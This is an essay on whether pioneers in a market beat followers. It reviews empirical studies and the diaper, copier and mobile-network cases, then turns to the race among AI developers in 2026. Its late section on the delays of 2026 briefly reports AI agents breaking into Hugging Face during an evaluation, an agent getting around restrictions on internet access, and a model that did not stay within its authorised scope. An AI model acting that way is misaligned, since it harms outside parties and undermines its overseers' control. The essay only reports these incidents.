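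Pioneering can be a good investment even if it leads to a long-term disadvantage. Suppose going first earns Tarnell $1 million a year more than following would for 13 years, and $1 million a year less forever after. If Tarnell discounts future money at 10% a year, the gain is worth about $7.1 million today and the later loss only about $2.9 million. Going first is the better choice at any discount rate above about 5.5%. Thirteen years is also long enough for a richer rival to do great harm. But the finding counts against the idea that an early lead reinforces itself, because the typical pioneer's profit advantage eventually reversed.

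Boulding and Christen identified three conditions that favoured pioneers: little learning by consumers, a strong market position and patent protection. A pioneer with all three could stay more profitable than its followers. Two of these conditions resemble mechanisms in Lieberman and Montgomery's theory, in which patents protect a technical lead and buyers who learn little stay with the brand they know.

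Results from China are as mixed as those from PIMS. Cui and Lui studied 4,480 firms in some 80 industries and found a small market-share advantage for first movers but little sign of a profit advantage. Luo and Peng found that among 96 manufacturers with foreign investors, earlier entrants earned higher returns on sales and equity. But during their first three years of operation, early entrants had a return on investment a little over half that of late entrants.

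### Two attempts to add up the studies

*Order of Entry and Business Performance* (Szymanski, Troy and Bharadwaj, 1995) reports a meta-analysis (a statistical combination of many studies' results) of pioneering and market share. On average, earlier entry was associated with a larger share. The paper also used PIMS data to compare two explanations of this pattern. The explanation in which the effect of entry order depends on what a business does and where it competes fitted better than the one in which the effect is the same for every business.

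Lieberman and Montgomery report that pioneers gained more share if they offered better service, spent more on research and development, made more of their own inputs or handled more of their own distribution, or shared facilities and customers with other parts of the same company. Pioneers also gained more in fast-growing markets and where customers bought often. They gained less if they shared marketing programmes with sister businesses. A pioneer that entered four months earlier by skipping deliberation would still need most of these things, and some, such as good service, take time to build.

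VanderWerf and Mahon (1997), in *Meta-Analysis of the Impact of Research Methods on Findings of First-Mover Advantage*, asked whether researchers' methods had produced their results. They compared statistical tests that used practices critics had questioned with tests that didn't. Tests that measured success by market share were much more likely to find an advantage than tests that used profit or survival. Researchers were also more likely to find one if they picked out individual industries to study or didn't measure the entrants' competitive strength. The result for competitive strength is consistent with a selection effect, in which stronger companies enter earlier. The data suggested that tests with none of the questioned practices would find a first-mover advantage no more often than expected by chance.

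That result is the most damaging in this literature, but it doesn't show that the advantage is zero. A weak effect is easy to miss in a small sample. Among PIMS consumer businesses, entry order accounts for 18% of the variation in market share, and a researcher needs about 40 businesses to have an 80% chance of detecting a link that strong. For profit, entry order accounts for only 2% of the variation, and the researcher needs nearly 400. Tests of profit would therefore find no effect more often than tests of share, even if pioneers did earn a little more. The result does make a large, general advantage in profit or survival unlikely, since researchers should have been able to detect one without the questioned practices.

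VanderWerf and Mahon also found little evidence that survivor bias had affected the results, which were much the same whether tests included or excluded failed entrants. This is less reassuring about firms that failed before researchers began tracking them than about firms that failed later, because both kinds of test could have missed the earlier failures.

### What nobody has managed to measure

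According to Franco et al. (2009), 839 peer-reviewed publications had neither proved nor refuted first-mover advantage. *Conundra and Progress* (Lieberman and Montgomery, 2013) attributes much of this to four sets of problems that remained unresolved 25 years after Lieberman and Montgomery's first paper.

The results depend partly on how advantage is measured, because profit, market share and survival often give conflicting answers. Market share is the easiest to measure but the most favourable to pioneers, since any firm that is alone in a market has all of it for a while. Survival is the closest test of the claim that slow firms will disappear, and Kalyanaram and his co-authors tentatively found no long-term link between it and entry order. Results vary by industry. Entry order made no difference to survival in 39 chemical industries or among 50 newspapers in small Iowa towns, while in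 medical imaging, later entrants lasted longer. Network effects are supposed in theory to protect pioneers, but across 45 office products and household durables they shortened pioneers' lives on average, though they helped larger pioneers and those with more radical products. Survival can also mislead because many start-ups hope to be bought by a larger company, and one whose founder sells it for a fortune may be recorded as a failure.

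Researchers also have to decide how long an advantage must last to count. Boulding and Christen's pioneers would appear to have an advantage in a study that stopped after ten years, but a disadvantage in one limited to businesses more than twenty years old. The right time to measure may depend more on changes in technology than on the number of years that have passed. UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs* describes a 2016 study of European mobile networks, in which the pioneers of second-generation (2G) service lost their advantages in market share and profit when the third generation arrived.

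Whether a company counts as a pioneer also depends on what its market includes and when that market began. Tarnell is a pioneer if its market is translating hearing aids, but more than a century late if its market is all hearing aids. Similarly, Xerox was the first to sell plain-paper copiers but not the first to sell copiers. Lieberman once tried to find out whether rushing to be first had helped the internet companies of the 1990s, but he gave up because he couldn't settle questions such as whether a firm that entered two days after another was also a first mover.

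Researchers also can't infer decision speed from entry order, because a business can enter first by starting its deliberation earlier. Tarnell deliberated for four months and still entered nine months before Vessby. Even if Vessby's managers had decided in a single afternoon after reading about Tarnell's launch, these studies would classify Tarnell, the slower decision-maker, as the pioneer. Researchers can therefore use entry order to test whether earlier moves win a lasting lead, but not whether faster decisions lead to earlier moves.

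Researchers also cannot directly observe how a pioneer would have done if it had waited. Cirik and Makadok proposed in 2023 that researchers get around the selection effect by comparing each pioneer's performance with an estimate of how it would have done had it not pioneered. For Tarnell, that means estimating how much it would have earned by entering second with the same engineers and cash, regardless of what Vessby earned.

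The remaining problem Lieberman and Montgomery raise is a kind of sample selection bias that they think researchers have largely overlooked. Some selection is built into the usual definition of a pioneer. Robinson and colleagues count a firm as an entrant only if it reaches a competitive scale, which in a national market for packaged goods means national distribution, because a firm that sells a few hundred units in one town never gets a chance at most first-mover advantages. Under this definition, the four small companies that went bankrupt selling translating hearing aids before Tarnell would count as failed attempts to enter, and Tarnell would be the pioneer. The definition suits a researcher studying what successful pioneers gain, but a board deciding whether to go first needs to know how many of the firms that tried went bankrupt as those four did.

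Lieberman told UCLA Anderson Review in 2026 that "on balance, first-movers don't do well", and that researchers still haven't worked out how to account for pioneers that went out of business. Company databases built from surveys are poorly suited to finding these firms, because a bankrupt firm has no employees to respond, so Golder and Tellis used documents written when the markets were new.

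## Market histories that count the pioneers that failed

Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, traced about 500 brands in 50 product categories using 125 books and 450 articles from 25 periodicals, without asking any company about its own past. They looked for writers who had described a market while it was new and had no stake in it, and they checked accounts against each other where possible. One of their examples shows why the date of a source matters. In the 1960s, the magazine *Financial World* praised Howard Johnson's, a pioneer of restaurant franchising, as the outstanding success among restaurant chains, a description most people today would guess referred to McDonald's.

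Managers' memories have the same weakness. In PIMS, 52% of firms call themselves pioneers. Golder and Tellis counted only the first firm to sell a product as the pioneer, however little it sold. They counted a brand as failed when it stopped selling in the category under its original name.

### What became of the first entrants

By this count, 47% of pioneers failed. Pioneers held an average of 10% of their markets, counting failures as zero, which is about a third of the usual PIMS figure. They led only 11% of their categories. Golder and Tellis also identified an early leader in each category, the firm with the largest share early in the market's growth. Early leaders entered an average of 13 years after pioneers, but only 8% of them failed, and just over half still led.

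| Categories | Number | Pioneers that failed | Pioneers' average share | Early leaders that failed | Early leaders' average share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 36 | 47% | 10% | 8% | 28% |
| Began before the Second World War | 20 | 50% | 13% | 10% | 35% |
| Began after it | 16 | 44% | 7% | 6% | 20% |
| Durable goods | 18 | 67% | 7% | 11% | 30% |
| Non-durable goods | 18 | 28% | 13% | 6% | 26% |

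These figures cover only 36 of the 50 categories. The other 14 include soap, flour and tea, which people have sold for so long that nobody can identify the pioneer. So the 47% represents 17 pioneers, the 11% four pioneers, and the 8% three early leaders. Even if the 36 were a random sample, the true failure rate for pioneers could plausibly be anywhere from about 31% to 64%.

The sample wasn't random, but its bias probably favours pioneers. Golder and Tellis began with 17 consumer products, and the results surprised them. They then added 12 categories known for long-lived leaders and seven, such as instant photography, with famous pioneers. Even so, two of those seven pioneers failed. All the categories were also well established, so the sample leaves out firms that pioneered products nobody wanted.

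Surviving pioneers had an average share of 19%, so leaving out the failures accounts for nearly half the gap between 10% and the roughly 30% in PIMS. This effect is larger than the one VanderWerf and Mahon found when they compared tests that included failed entrants with tests that didn't. Golder and Tellis attribute the rest of the gap mainly to surveys that mistake early leaders for pioneers.

The four pioneers that still led were Crisco in vegetable shortening, Coca-Cola in cola, Bell in telephones and RCA in colour television. Only Crisco clearly led because it was first. Bell came to dominate telephones after settling a patent dispute with Western Union, to which it agreed to pay 20% of its revenues for 17 years. The original Coca-Cola contained cocaine, which may partly explain why customers kept buying it. Lieberman and Montgomery credit CBS, not RCA, with introducing colour television.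 If they are right, only three pioneers still led.

Of 25 brands that led their categories in 1923, 19 still led in 1983, according to a much-cited list in *Advertising Age*. But in the 12 of those categories whose origins Golder and Tellis could trace, only Crisco had been first. Kellogg entered breakfast cereal 43 years after Granula, and Gillette entered safety razors 27 years after Star. Leads can evidently last for generations, but most of these belonged to latecomers. Golder later disputed even that market shares are generally stable, according to the Tuck School of Business's *Data Speaks Volumes, If You Know How to Listen*.

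Data on how long pioneers led their markets exist only for the 16 post-war categories. The average was 12 years, but a few pioneers that led for much longer raised it, and the median was five. Early leaders in those categories entered an average of five years after the pioneer. A pioneer that skipped four months of deliberation would have lengthened a five-year head start by about 7%. But some followers entered much sooner. Remington Rand sold the first mainframe computer in 1951, IBM made its first sale in 1953, and IBM dominated the market by 1955.

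### The history of the disposable diaper

Johnson & Johnson's Chux was the first brand of disposable diaper. Golder and Tellis date its launch to 1950. Strecker, in *Invention of Pampers*, reports that the company launched it before the United States entered the Second World War and soon withdrew it to save the fabric for military supplies. Either date gave Johnson & Johnson a head start of more than a decade, but the company gained little from it. Chux were crude and expensive, and parents used them mainly when travelling.

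Procter & Gamble introduced Pampers in 1961. Mothers liked them, but at ten cents each, or about a dollar in today's money, they cost too much to throw away. A diaper service charged five cents at most, and washing a diaper at home cost one or two, according to Conversable Economist's *History of the Disposable Diaper* (2026). P&G's engineers spent several years developing a machine as long as a city block that could make 400 diapers a minute. After a successful test at 5.5 cents each, P&G began selling Pampers nationally in 1966. By 1973, disposables made up 42% of the American diaper market, according to Works in Progress.

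Rivals soon followed. When Time published *The Great Diaper Battle*, P&G had at least three quarters of the market, Chux was a distant second, and Kimberly-Clark was still testing a diaper with adhesive tabs that replaced safety pins. Scott Paper entered the market and later gave up, but Kimberly-Clark persisted. P&G led for most of the next three decades, but by August 1999 Kimberly-Clark had 44% of a $4.2 billion market and P&G had 36% (Parry 2001, *Pampers*).

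P&G started late and then took five years to go from its first sales to a national launch. It used the time to lower the price, which created the mass market. Johnson & Johnson could have made its decisions about Chux much faster and still lost, unless one of them led to a cheaper diaper. But the history doesn't show that followers can take as long as they like. Kimberly-Clark entered only two years after the national launch of Pampers, with a useful improvement, and still needed about thirty years to pull clearly ahead.

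Golder and Tellis think early leaders succeed because they see an opportunity and commit large resources to it. In MIT Sloan Management Review, they later named five causes of lasting leadership: vision, persistence, commitment, innovation and asset leverage (using strengths built up elsewhere). P&G fits this list well. But the list comes from looking back at winners, and Scott Paper may have had most of those qualities too.

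### Was Xerox a pioneer?

When Xerox entered the office copier business in 1959, *Business Week* warned that it would face about 30 established manufacturers. Golder and Tellis therefore classify Xerox as a follower, nine years behind 3M's Thermofax. Robinson and colleagues argue instead that Xerox pioneered a separate market, because customers didn't regard its machine as a close substitute for the older ones. The older machines needed inconvenient coated paper and cost 19 to 25 cents a copy, while Xerox's used plain paper and cost users about five cents a copy. Even industry experts didn't recognize this as a new market at the time.

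Robinson and colleagues redefine seven other categories similarly. They count Miller Lite as the first light beer because Trommer's Red Letter, released 14 years earlier, came from a small Brooklyn brewer and lasted about six weeks. They count Pampers as the first disposable diaper for home use, and Hershey as the first maker of chocolate bars, since Whitman's had sold chocolate in blocks of a pound or more. With all eight changes, pioneers lead 12 of the 36 categories instead of four.

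Golder and Tellis had anticipated this kind of objection. They argue that if researchers may divide a market finely enough, every leader becomes the pioneer of something, and no evidence could count against first-mover advantage. Some of the changes seem fair, such as the one for light beer. The change for diapers is harder to accept, because it makes P&G the pioneer by defining the market in terms of the reason P&G succeeded. A firm also has to decide before anyone knows where the market's boundaries will fall. In 1950, 3M could not have known that it was pioneering coated-paper copying and not copying in general. Even after all eight changes, a firm other than the pioneer leads two thirds of the categories.

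The low failure rate of early leaders is more misleading. A firm becomes an early leader by outselling everyone else, so comparing early leaders with pioneers means comparing firms that had already succeeded with all the firms that went first. A company can choose to go first, but one that waits can only hope to become an early leader. To know whether waiting improves a firm's chances, a board would need the failure rate of all the firms that waited, most of which never led a market.

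The study covered 500 brands in 50 categories, an average of ten per category, so a brand picked at random would have a 10% chance of leading and an average share of at most 10%. Pioneers led 11% of the time and had an average share of 10%, so by this measure going first neither helped nor hurt much. The comparison is crude because the number of brands varied between categories and the researchers surely missed some small ones. If they missed many, pioneers did better than the average brand.

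Golder and Tellis didn't measure profits, so a pioneer that failed in this sense may still have made money. A brand that made a good profit for eight years and then disappeared counts as a failure.

### Industrial markets in which pioneers lasted longer

Robinson and Min (2002) compared pioneers with early followers without selecting firms for their success. They used the *Thomas Register of American Manufacturers*, an annual buying guide that sorts industrial products into tens of thousands of narrow categories, to identify 167 markets that began with a single manufacturer in the 1960s, 1970s or 1980s. They tracked each pioneer and every firm that entered in the first year the pioneer had competitors, 267 early followers in all. After five years, 87% of the pioneers and 70% of the early followers were still listed. After ten years, 66% of the pioneers and 48% of the early followers were.

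Some of that difference exists because pioneers had no competitors at the start. Counting only from the first rival's arrival reduces the ten-year gap from 18 percentage points to 7. A gap of 7 points could easily be due to chance, although the pioneers' lead was statistically significant once Robinson and Min allowed for differences between firms and industries. Pioneers were more likely to survive if they had a longer lead time. Early followers did best when they entered about two years after the pioneer, which gave them time to learn from it before it was too well established.

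The method favours pioneers in one respect, because it leaves out many of their worst failures. Every market in the sample lasted at least ten years, and the search missed nearly all the markets that collapsed soon after they began. When nobody wants a pioneer's product, its market usually collapses too.

These results conflict less with the 47% failure rate than they seem to. Robinson and Min measured survival after ten years, while Golder and Tellis followed some brands for more than a century. Two thirds of pioneers could survive a decade and about half survive to the end of the longer study. The studies also covered different types of firm. The *Thomas Register* mostly leaves out companies that sell only locally, as Trommer's did, and the consumer durables that had a 67% failure rate differ greatly from industrial machinery and chemicals.

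A pioneer can outlive the typical follower and still lose to the best one. Suppose a market has one pioneer with a 28% chance of becoming the leader and nine followers with an 8% chance each. The pioneer is three and a half times as likely to lead as any particular follower, but there is a 72% chance that the leader will be a follower. A company with a choice would therefore rather be the pioneer, but one that is too late to be first can still find many examples of followers that became leaders.

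### What buyers want, and when they know what to call it

*Deconstructing the Pioneer's Advantage* (Bohlmann, Golder and Mitra, 2002) tries to explain why pioneers keep some markets and lose others. In its model, the pioneer can claim the most popular version of a product, but later entrants can use newer technology to make a better product for less money. The paper calls this later advantage a vintage effect.

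In the 36 categories with data on vintage effects, pioneers had smaller shares and failed more often where those effects were strong. In the 12 of those categories that also had data on buyers' preferences, pioneers did better where variety mattered more to buyers and worse where quality mattered more.

Twelve categories is a small sample, but the pattern fits the earlier finding that pioneers failed more than twice as often in durable goods, where technology tends to change more. This is a disadvantage for Tarnell, because buyers of a translating hearing aid mostly want accurate translation, and Vessby can use whatever translation software is best nine months later. An AI-run firm that entered first would have the same problem.

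Suarez, Grodal and Gotsopoulos (2015), in *Perfect timing?*, propose that the window of opportunity for entering a new industry opens when a dominant category emerges and closes when a dominant design does. A dominant category is an idea of what the product is that most people share, and a dominant design is a way of making it that firms have largely settled on. Before "smartphone" caught on, a company might have found itself selling a "PDA phone" or an "all in one device", according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *One Critical Strategy New Products Often Overlook*. A company that enters that early has to teach customers what the product is, under a name that may not last.

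The window is a theoretical proposal, and its start and end may be easier to identify in hindsight, as the market for plain-paper copying was. One sign companies can watch for is the winning label for a product category, which usually appears just before an industry starts to grow fast and consolidate, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Mastering the 'Name Your Product Category' Game*. A board that takes five months to commit would lose little if the window then stayed open for three years, but it would miss a three-month window unless it began deliberating before the label appeared. A rival that decided instantly and entered a year too early would also miss the best time.

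### The same firm, had it waited

All these studies compare pioneers with other companies. Cirik and Makadok (2023), in *First-Mover Advantages Versus First-Mover Benefits*, distinguish that comparison from the one a firm needs, with itself as a follower. Suppose Tarnell earns $10 million by going first and Vessby earns $6 million by following. Cirik and Makadok would call the $4 million difference Tarnell's first-mover advantage. But if Tarnell, with its better engineers, would have earned $11 million as the follower, going first cost it $1 million. They call this second quantity the first-mover benefit, and here it is negative. (Most other writers use "first-mover advantage" to mean the benefit.)

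The two can also differ in the other direction. Imagine a start-up that earns $2 million as a pioneer, while the large company that follows it earns $6 million. If the start-up had waited, the large company would have taken the whole market. The start-up was therefore right to go first, even though it earned much less than its follower. MITS may be a similar case. Golder and Tellis name it as the pioneer of the personal computer, in 1975. IBM entered in 1981 and became the leader, but that does little to show that MITS should have waited until then to launch its first computer against IBM.

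Usually nobody can observe how much a firm benefits from moving first, so Cirik and Makadok offer a formal model of how far the observed advantage can differ from that benefit when firms have different resources and information. A human-run company considering handing its strategy to AI has the same problem. It needs to know how it would do if it stopped deliberating, and it can't learn that from the success of a richer AI-run rival.

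Lieberman also thinks the answer depends on the firm. In the 2026 UCLA Anderson Review feature, he suggests that giants should probably aim to be fast followers, ready to move in once a pioneer has borne the cost of creating the market. They still need speed, but mainly to respond to a pioneer. He says the only good option for small start-ups is to pioneer a market or at least a niche, though pioneering didn't help most of the internet companies of the 1990s. Being a late follower is probably a bad goal. Patents help pioneers in some industries but guarantee nothing, and luck seems to matter more than researchers like to admit. He concludes only that going first "is better in some circumstances", which he finds wholly unsatisfying.

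## How soon followers catch up, from manufacturing to frontier AI

Lieberman's advice that large companies should be fast followers works only if they can still catch up, and the order in which companies entered a market doesn't show whether they can. Researchers began by studying the first entrant to a market but have since moved on to entry timing, order and lead time, according to *Entry Timing Advantages* (Fosfuri, Lanzolla and Suarez, 2013).

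Suppose a firm with a market to itself makes $1 million a month, and that once a second firm arrives, the two make equal profits. Each month of lead time then puts Tarnell $1 million further ahead of Vessby. But Vessby has less to spend. If Tarnell's engineering and manufacture cost $14 million and Vessby can copy the result for 65% of that, Vessby saves $4.9 million. In general, the first mover finishes ahead by

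*mL* − (1 − *c*)*K*

where *m* is the monthly profit of a firm on its own, *L* is the lead time in months, *K* is what the first mover spent, and *c* is the fraction of *K* that the follower has to spend. With Vessby nine months behind, Tarnell finishes $4.1 million ahead. With Vessby nine years behind, Tarnell finishes $103 million ahead. If Vessby had needed only four months, it would have finished $900,000 ahead of Tarnell despite coming second.

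The equal split favors Vessby, since pioneers usually keep a larger share of the market. Brown and Lattin (1994), in *Investigating the Relationship Between Time in Market and Pioneering Advantage*, argued that a brand gains from time in the market because it can shape what buyers learn and come to prefer. Huff and Robinson (1994), in *The Impact of Leadtime and Years of Competitive Rivalry on Pioneer Market Share Advantages*, found that packaged-goods pioneers gained more from longer leads, but that second entrants had closed the gap after more than two decades of competition. Third and later entrants still trailed. All of these brands had survived, so the result describes how long catching up takes for firms that stay in business.

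### The price and pace of imitation

The 65% in the example is a measured average. Mansfield's *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* describes the first empirical study of imitation costs, which he published with Schwartz and Wagner in 1981. They collected data on 48 new products from chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms in the American Northeast. Rivals had already copied 34 of the products, and the innovating firms estimated what copying the other 14 would take. The costs covered everything from research to building the factory and launching the product, including inventing around any patent. On average, an imitator spent about 65% as much as the innovator and took about 70% as long to get from the start of research to the first sale.

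Individual products varied widely around those averages. For about half the products, copying cost either less than 40% or more than 90% of what the original cost to develop. For about half, copying took either less than 40% of the original development time or longer than the original. One product in seven cost at least as much to copy as to invent. In many of those cases, years of making related products had given the innovator know-how that patents don't disclose and rivals can't easily get.

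Patents gave innovators limited protection. Rivals copied 60% of the successful patented products within four years, a figure that leaves out unsuccessful products, which rivals had little reason to copy. The firms estimated that a patent raised the cost of imitation by a median of 11%, with medians of about 30% in prescription drugs, 10% in chemicals and 7% in electronics and machinery. For two of the unpatented products, a patent would have made copying cheaper and faster, because the innovator would have had to reveal a secret. Mansfield also found that cheaper imitation made rivals more likely to enter within four years. In later work cited by Lieberman and Montgomery, he found that the details of new products and processes tended to leak within a year of launch.

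Tarnell took nineteen months to develop its aid, manufacture it and get it approved. If Vessby started work on the day Tarnell's aid reached the shops and took 70% as long, it would arrive about thirteen months later. It actually took nine months, 47% of Tarnell's time, which is fast but well within the range Mansfield found.

Slow deliberation costs a follower money too. If Vessby's managers take four months to decide whether to copy Tarnell, and only then start nine months of work, Tarnell's lead time rises from nine months to thirteen and Tarnell gains another $4 million on Vessby. But a follower can start deliberating before its rival launches. Vessby's managers could have decided in advance what they would do if a translating aid sold well.

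Followers have also become much faster over the last century. *First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887-1986* (Agarwal and Gort, 2001) covers 46 major new products in the United States. Around 1900, competitors arrived an average of almost 33 years after a product's commercial introduction. For products introduced between 1967 and 1986, the average was 3.4 years. Agarwal and Gort attribute the change partly to larger markets but mostly to knowledge and skills moving more easily between firms, which reduced the first mover's cost advantage.

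Four months of deliberation would take up about 1% of a 33-year interval but 10% of a 3.4-year one, so the same delay has come to matter more. If the interval had kept shrinking at the same rate, it would now be nine or ten months, but this is only an extrapolation across four decades in which much else changed. A competitor that has entered a market also hasn't necessarily caught up. Lieberman and Montgomery describe a 2003 study by Vakratsas and colleagues in which followers entered newer product categories faster than older ones, but the faster response didn't completely overcome the pioneers' advantage.

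### What 3G did to Europe's mobile pioneers

A follower may not need to catch up by imitation if a new technology makes the pioneer's experience less valuable. Gomez, Lanzolla and Maicas (2016), in *The Role of Industry Dynamics in the Persistence of First Mover Advantages*, tested this on 65 mobile operators in 19 European countries between 1998 and 2008, when the operators moved from 2G to 3G networks. The setting suits the question because entry dates are clear and the new technology was a common standard that no operator controlled. The data also include every operator active in the period, so survivor bias shouldn't be a problem after 1998.

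Between 1999 and 2008, the followers' average profit margin, before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation, rose from 4% to 28%, while the pioneers' rose from 37% to 39%. The gap narrowed from 33 percentage points to 11.

Some of that catching up would have happened without 3G, as young companies found customers and spread their costs. Gomez and colleagues therefore estimated how being first affected an operator's results after allowing for its previous results, the number of competitors, market growth and fixed differences between firms. Being first added 4.44 percentage points to an operator's margin in each period before 3G reached a country, and 1.58 points afterwards. For market share, they report a fall from 1.39 points to 1.27. The second figure seems too high because it includes a small gain from 3G that followers also receive in the model. Without that gain, the advantage after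 3G is about 0.94 points.

These effects accumulate, because part of each period's result carries over into the next. The estimated carry-over for margins is 0.722, so a boost of 4.44 points in every period eventually produces a gap of

4.44 / (1 − 0.722) ≈ 16 points

if nothing else changes. After 3G, the same calculation gives about 6 points. For market share, which has a carry-over of 0.929, the gap falls from about 20 points to about 13.

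UCLA Anderson Review overstates the result when it says the pioneers' advantages disappeared when 3G arrived. Pioneers lost nearly two thirds of their profit advantage and about a third of their market share advantage, and the evidence on share is statistically weak. In Cass Business School's *Get in first for a lead that lasts*, Lanzolla said that first movers in most of these countries had been consistently more successful than later entrants. Fernández and Usero (2007), in *The erosion of pioneer advantage in the European mobile telecommunications industry*, used data from 1993 to 2005 and also found that pioneers had an advantage, but that it eroded.

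When a market grew unusually quickly, followers could sign up new customers without having to win them from the pioneer, and the pioneer's advantage in market share shrank. Its advantage in profit didn't shrink significantly, perhaps because pioneers still had lower costs and could charge more. The results broadly fit Suarez and Lanzolla's prediction that change in technology and markets shrinks pioneers' leads. In this industry, though, the average pioneer stayed ahead despite one major change of technology over a decade.

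### Months and weeks among AI developers

The lead changes hands much more often among the companies that build the most capable AI models. The research institute Epoch AI found that the lead in capability had changed hands 17 times and that the median leader had held it for about seven weeks. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, so anyone with enough computing power can run the models, while developers of closed models keep the parameters private and sell access. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models trailed closed ones by about four months.

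Tarnell's deliberation also takes four months. An AI developer that took four extra months to approve a closed model might find on launch day that customers could already download an equally good model. The delay would last about two and a half times as long as a typical turn in the lead. By this measure, slow deliberation is a large disadvantage in AI. But frequent changes in the lead also make any single loss less serious, because no lead has proved permanent so far and a developer that misses one turn can try again with its next model.

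A lag in capability is also not quite the same as lead time, because a follower that always trails by four months reaches each level of performance soon after the leader but never catches up. Whether the lag protects the leader depends on what customers need. A company that uses AI to process invoices needs a model that is good enough, and once several are, it can choose by price. A company that designs drugs may always pay for the best model, in which case a four-month lag could keep the follower out of that business for as long as the lag lasts.

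Comparisons of released models also omit any work developers keep private. If a leader finishes a better model and withholds it, followers will seem to catch up even though the leader's technical lead is unchanged.

### Who is ahead in sales

AI companies' commercial positions have changed more slowly than the lead in capability. OpenAI fell behind its rival Anthropic in sales in 2026. Anthropic's coding tool was part of the reason, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). The latest full quarter with figures available for both companies is July to September.

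| Third quarter of 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | About $10 billion | $16.96 billion |
| Growth from the second quarter | Nearly 50% | About 47% |
| Operating loss | $10.9 billion | $567 million |
| Adjusted operating margin | −109% | 15% |

Anthropic's figures are more reliable than OpenAI's. Anthropic disclosed its results as it prepared to sell shares to the public. OpenAI's come from reports of an investor call on 10 November, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) attributes the revenue figure to an unnamed person familiar with the matter. The Russian technology site iXBT also explains in *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026) that Anthropic counts the full value of sales made through cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of them. If a customer pays a cloud company $100 and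 the cloud company keeps $20, Anthropic records $100 and OpenAI may record $80. So Anthropic's real lead is probably smaller than the table shows.

News reports often give a run rate instead, which is recent sales scaled up to a full year. Run rates are unaudited, and two reports about the same month can differ widely. In late September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that unnamed sources put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue at nearly $70 billion. According to iXBT, OpenAI told investors the same month that its annualised revenue was about $50 billion.

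The lower figure fits the quarter's sales better. Sales of $10 billion in three months equal an annual rate of $40 billion. A company growing steadily by 50% a quarter ends the quarter selling at about 1.2 times its average rate, which would be about $49 billion a year. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, multiplied by four, is about $68 billion.

### The delays of 2026

In the summer and autumn of 2026, both companies deliberately slowed some of their work. In July, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI then paused for two weeks some of the training that prepares its newest models for release, and it delayed its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026). It began releasing its GPT-6 Astra model on 3 September.

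On 20 September, an agent in a training run got around OpenAI's restrictions on internet access. By 25 September, OpenAI had announced a wider pause covering other training of its most capable models. Reuters then reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do.

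Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. It still released new models on 1 and 22 September.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenues both grew by nearly half in the third quarter, and Anthropic's stayed at about 1.7 times OpenAI's. Anthropic's growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Those rates imply that it added about $6.8 billion to its quarterly revenue in the second quarter and about $5.4 billion in the third.

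OpenAI's trouble seems to have come later. In November The Straits Times described OpenAI as having regained momentum through new models, price cuts and AI agents. But EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that annualised revenue at the end of November was the same as two months earlier, and that quarterly performance was nearly 20% below the company's projections.

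Withholding the model may explain OpenAI's flat autumn revenue, which would support the view that slow firms lose, but other explanations also fit the timing. OpenAI had cut its prices, so its revenue could have stayed flat while customers used more AI. In October it also launched GPT-6.1 Terra, a model for high-volume tasks such as invoice processing, priced at half as much as two others in its range. Some customers may have moved to the cheaper model, or to Anthropic's new ones. Others may have been put off by news of the break-ins that led to the pauses.

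Both companies paused, so Anthropic's results can't show how OpenAI would have done without a delay. Even if only one had paused, two companies would be too few to average out their other differences. The timing of any effect is also uncertain, because a company's sales in a given quarter come mostly from models it has already trained. Training time lost in August might not reduce revenue until the following year. The third-quarter figures, which run to the end of September, can't include sales lost by cancelling an October release.

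The evidence doesn't include the comparison that Cirik and Makadok ask for, between how OpenAI did and how it would have done if it had released GPT-6.1 Astra on time. The release might have brought in billions of dollars, but the model might also have broken into a customer's systems and cost OpenAI more than the delay did.

OpenAI's projections are the closest we have to that comparison, since a projection is a guess at what would have happened without surprises. Suppose the projections included the October release and the whole shortfall came from cancelling it. If annualised revenue fell short by the same percentage, the delay would have cost OpenAI about $12 billion a year, or $1 billion a month. That would be a significant but not decisive disadvantage for a company with $50 billion in annual sales, which was raising money in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Both assumptions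 could easily be wrong, and companies miss their projections for many reasons.

Even a reliable estimate would measure how far delay sets a company back, which isn't quite the same as how far deliberation does. OpenAI and Anthropic paused because their safeguards had failed, not because their directors needed more time to weigh a strategy. An AI chief executive that noticed the same failures might have ordered the same pauses, but sooner.

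### What followers haven't matched

Some of a leading developer's advantages don't appear in model comparisons. According to PYMNTS, OpenAI told investors that about 100 million people paid for ChatGPT, or 8.5% of its weekly users, which implies nearly 1.2 billion users a week. A rival that matches the model on every test still has to persuade those people to switch. Their questions and complaints may also help OpenAI improve its next model, and a rival with fewer users would have less of this feedback.

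So far, OpenAI has found it hard to turn its users into a lead in sales. In August it said its advertising business was on course for $1 billion a year, which is less than a dollar a year for each weekly user. Its president, Greg Brockman, says most of its revenue now comes from corporate customers. Anthropic is strong in that part of the market because of its programming tools. Having the most users didn't prevent a competitor from overtaking OpenAI in revenue, though it may well have limited the damage.

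Computing power is probably harder to match. OpenAI's revenue and operating loss imply that it spent about $21 billion in three months, and Anthropic's figures imply about $17.5 billion. Not all of that went on chips and data centres, but a follower that wanted to train comparable models and serve as many customers would need to spend on a similar scale. A follower can download an open-weight model for almost nothing, but few companies could raise the money to run it for hundreds of millions of people. More computing power may also help a developer build its next model sooner, which would matter most if AI progress compounds.

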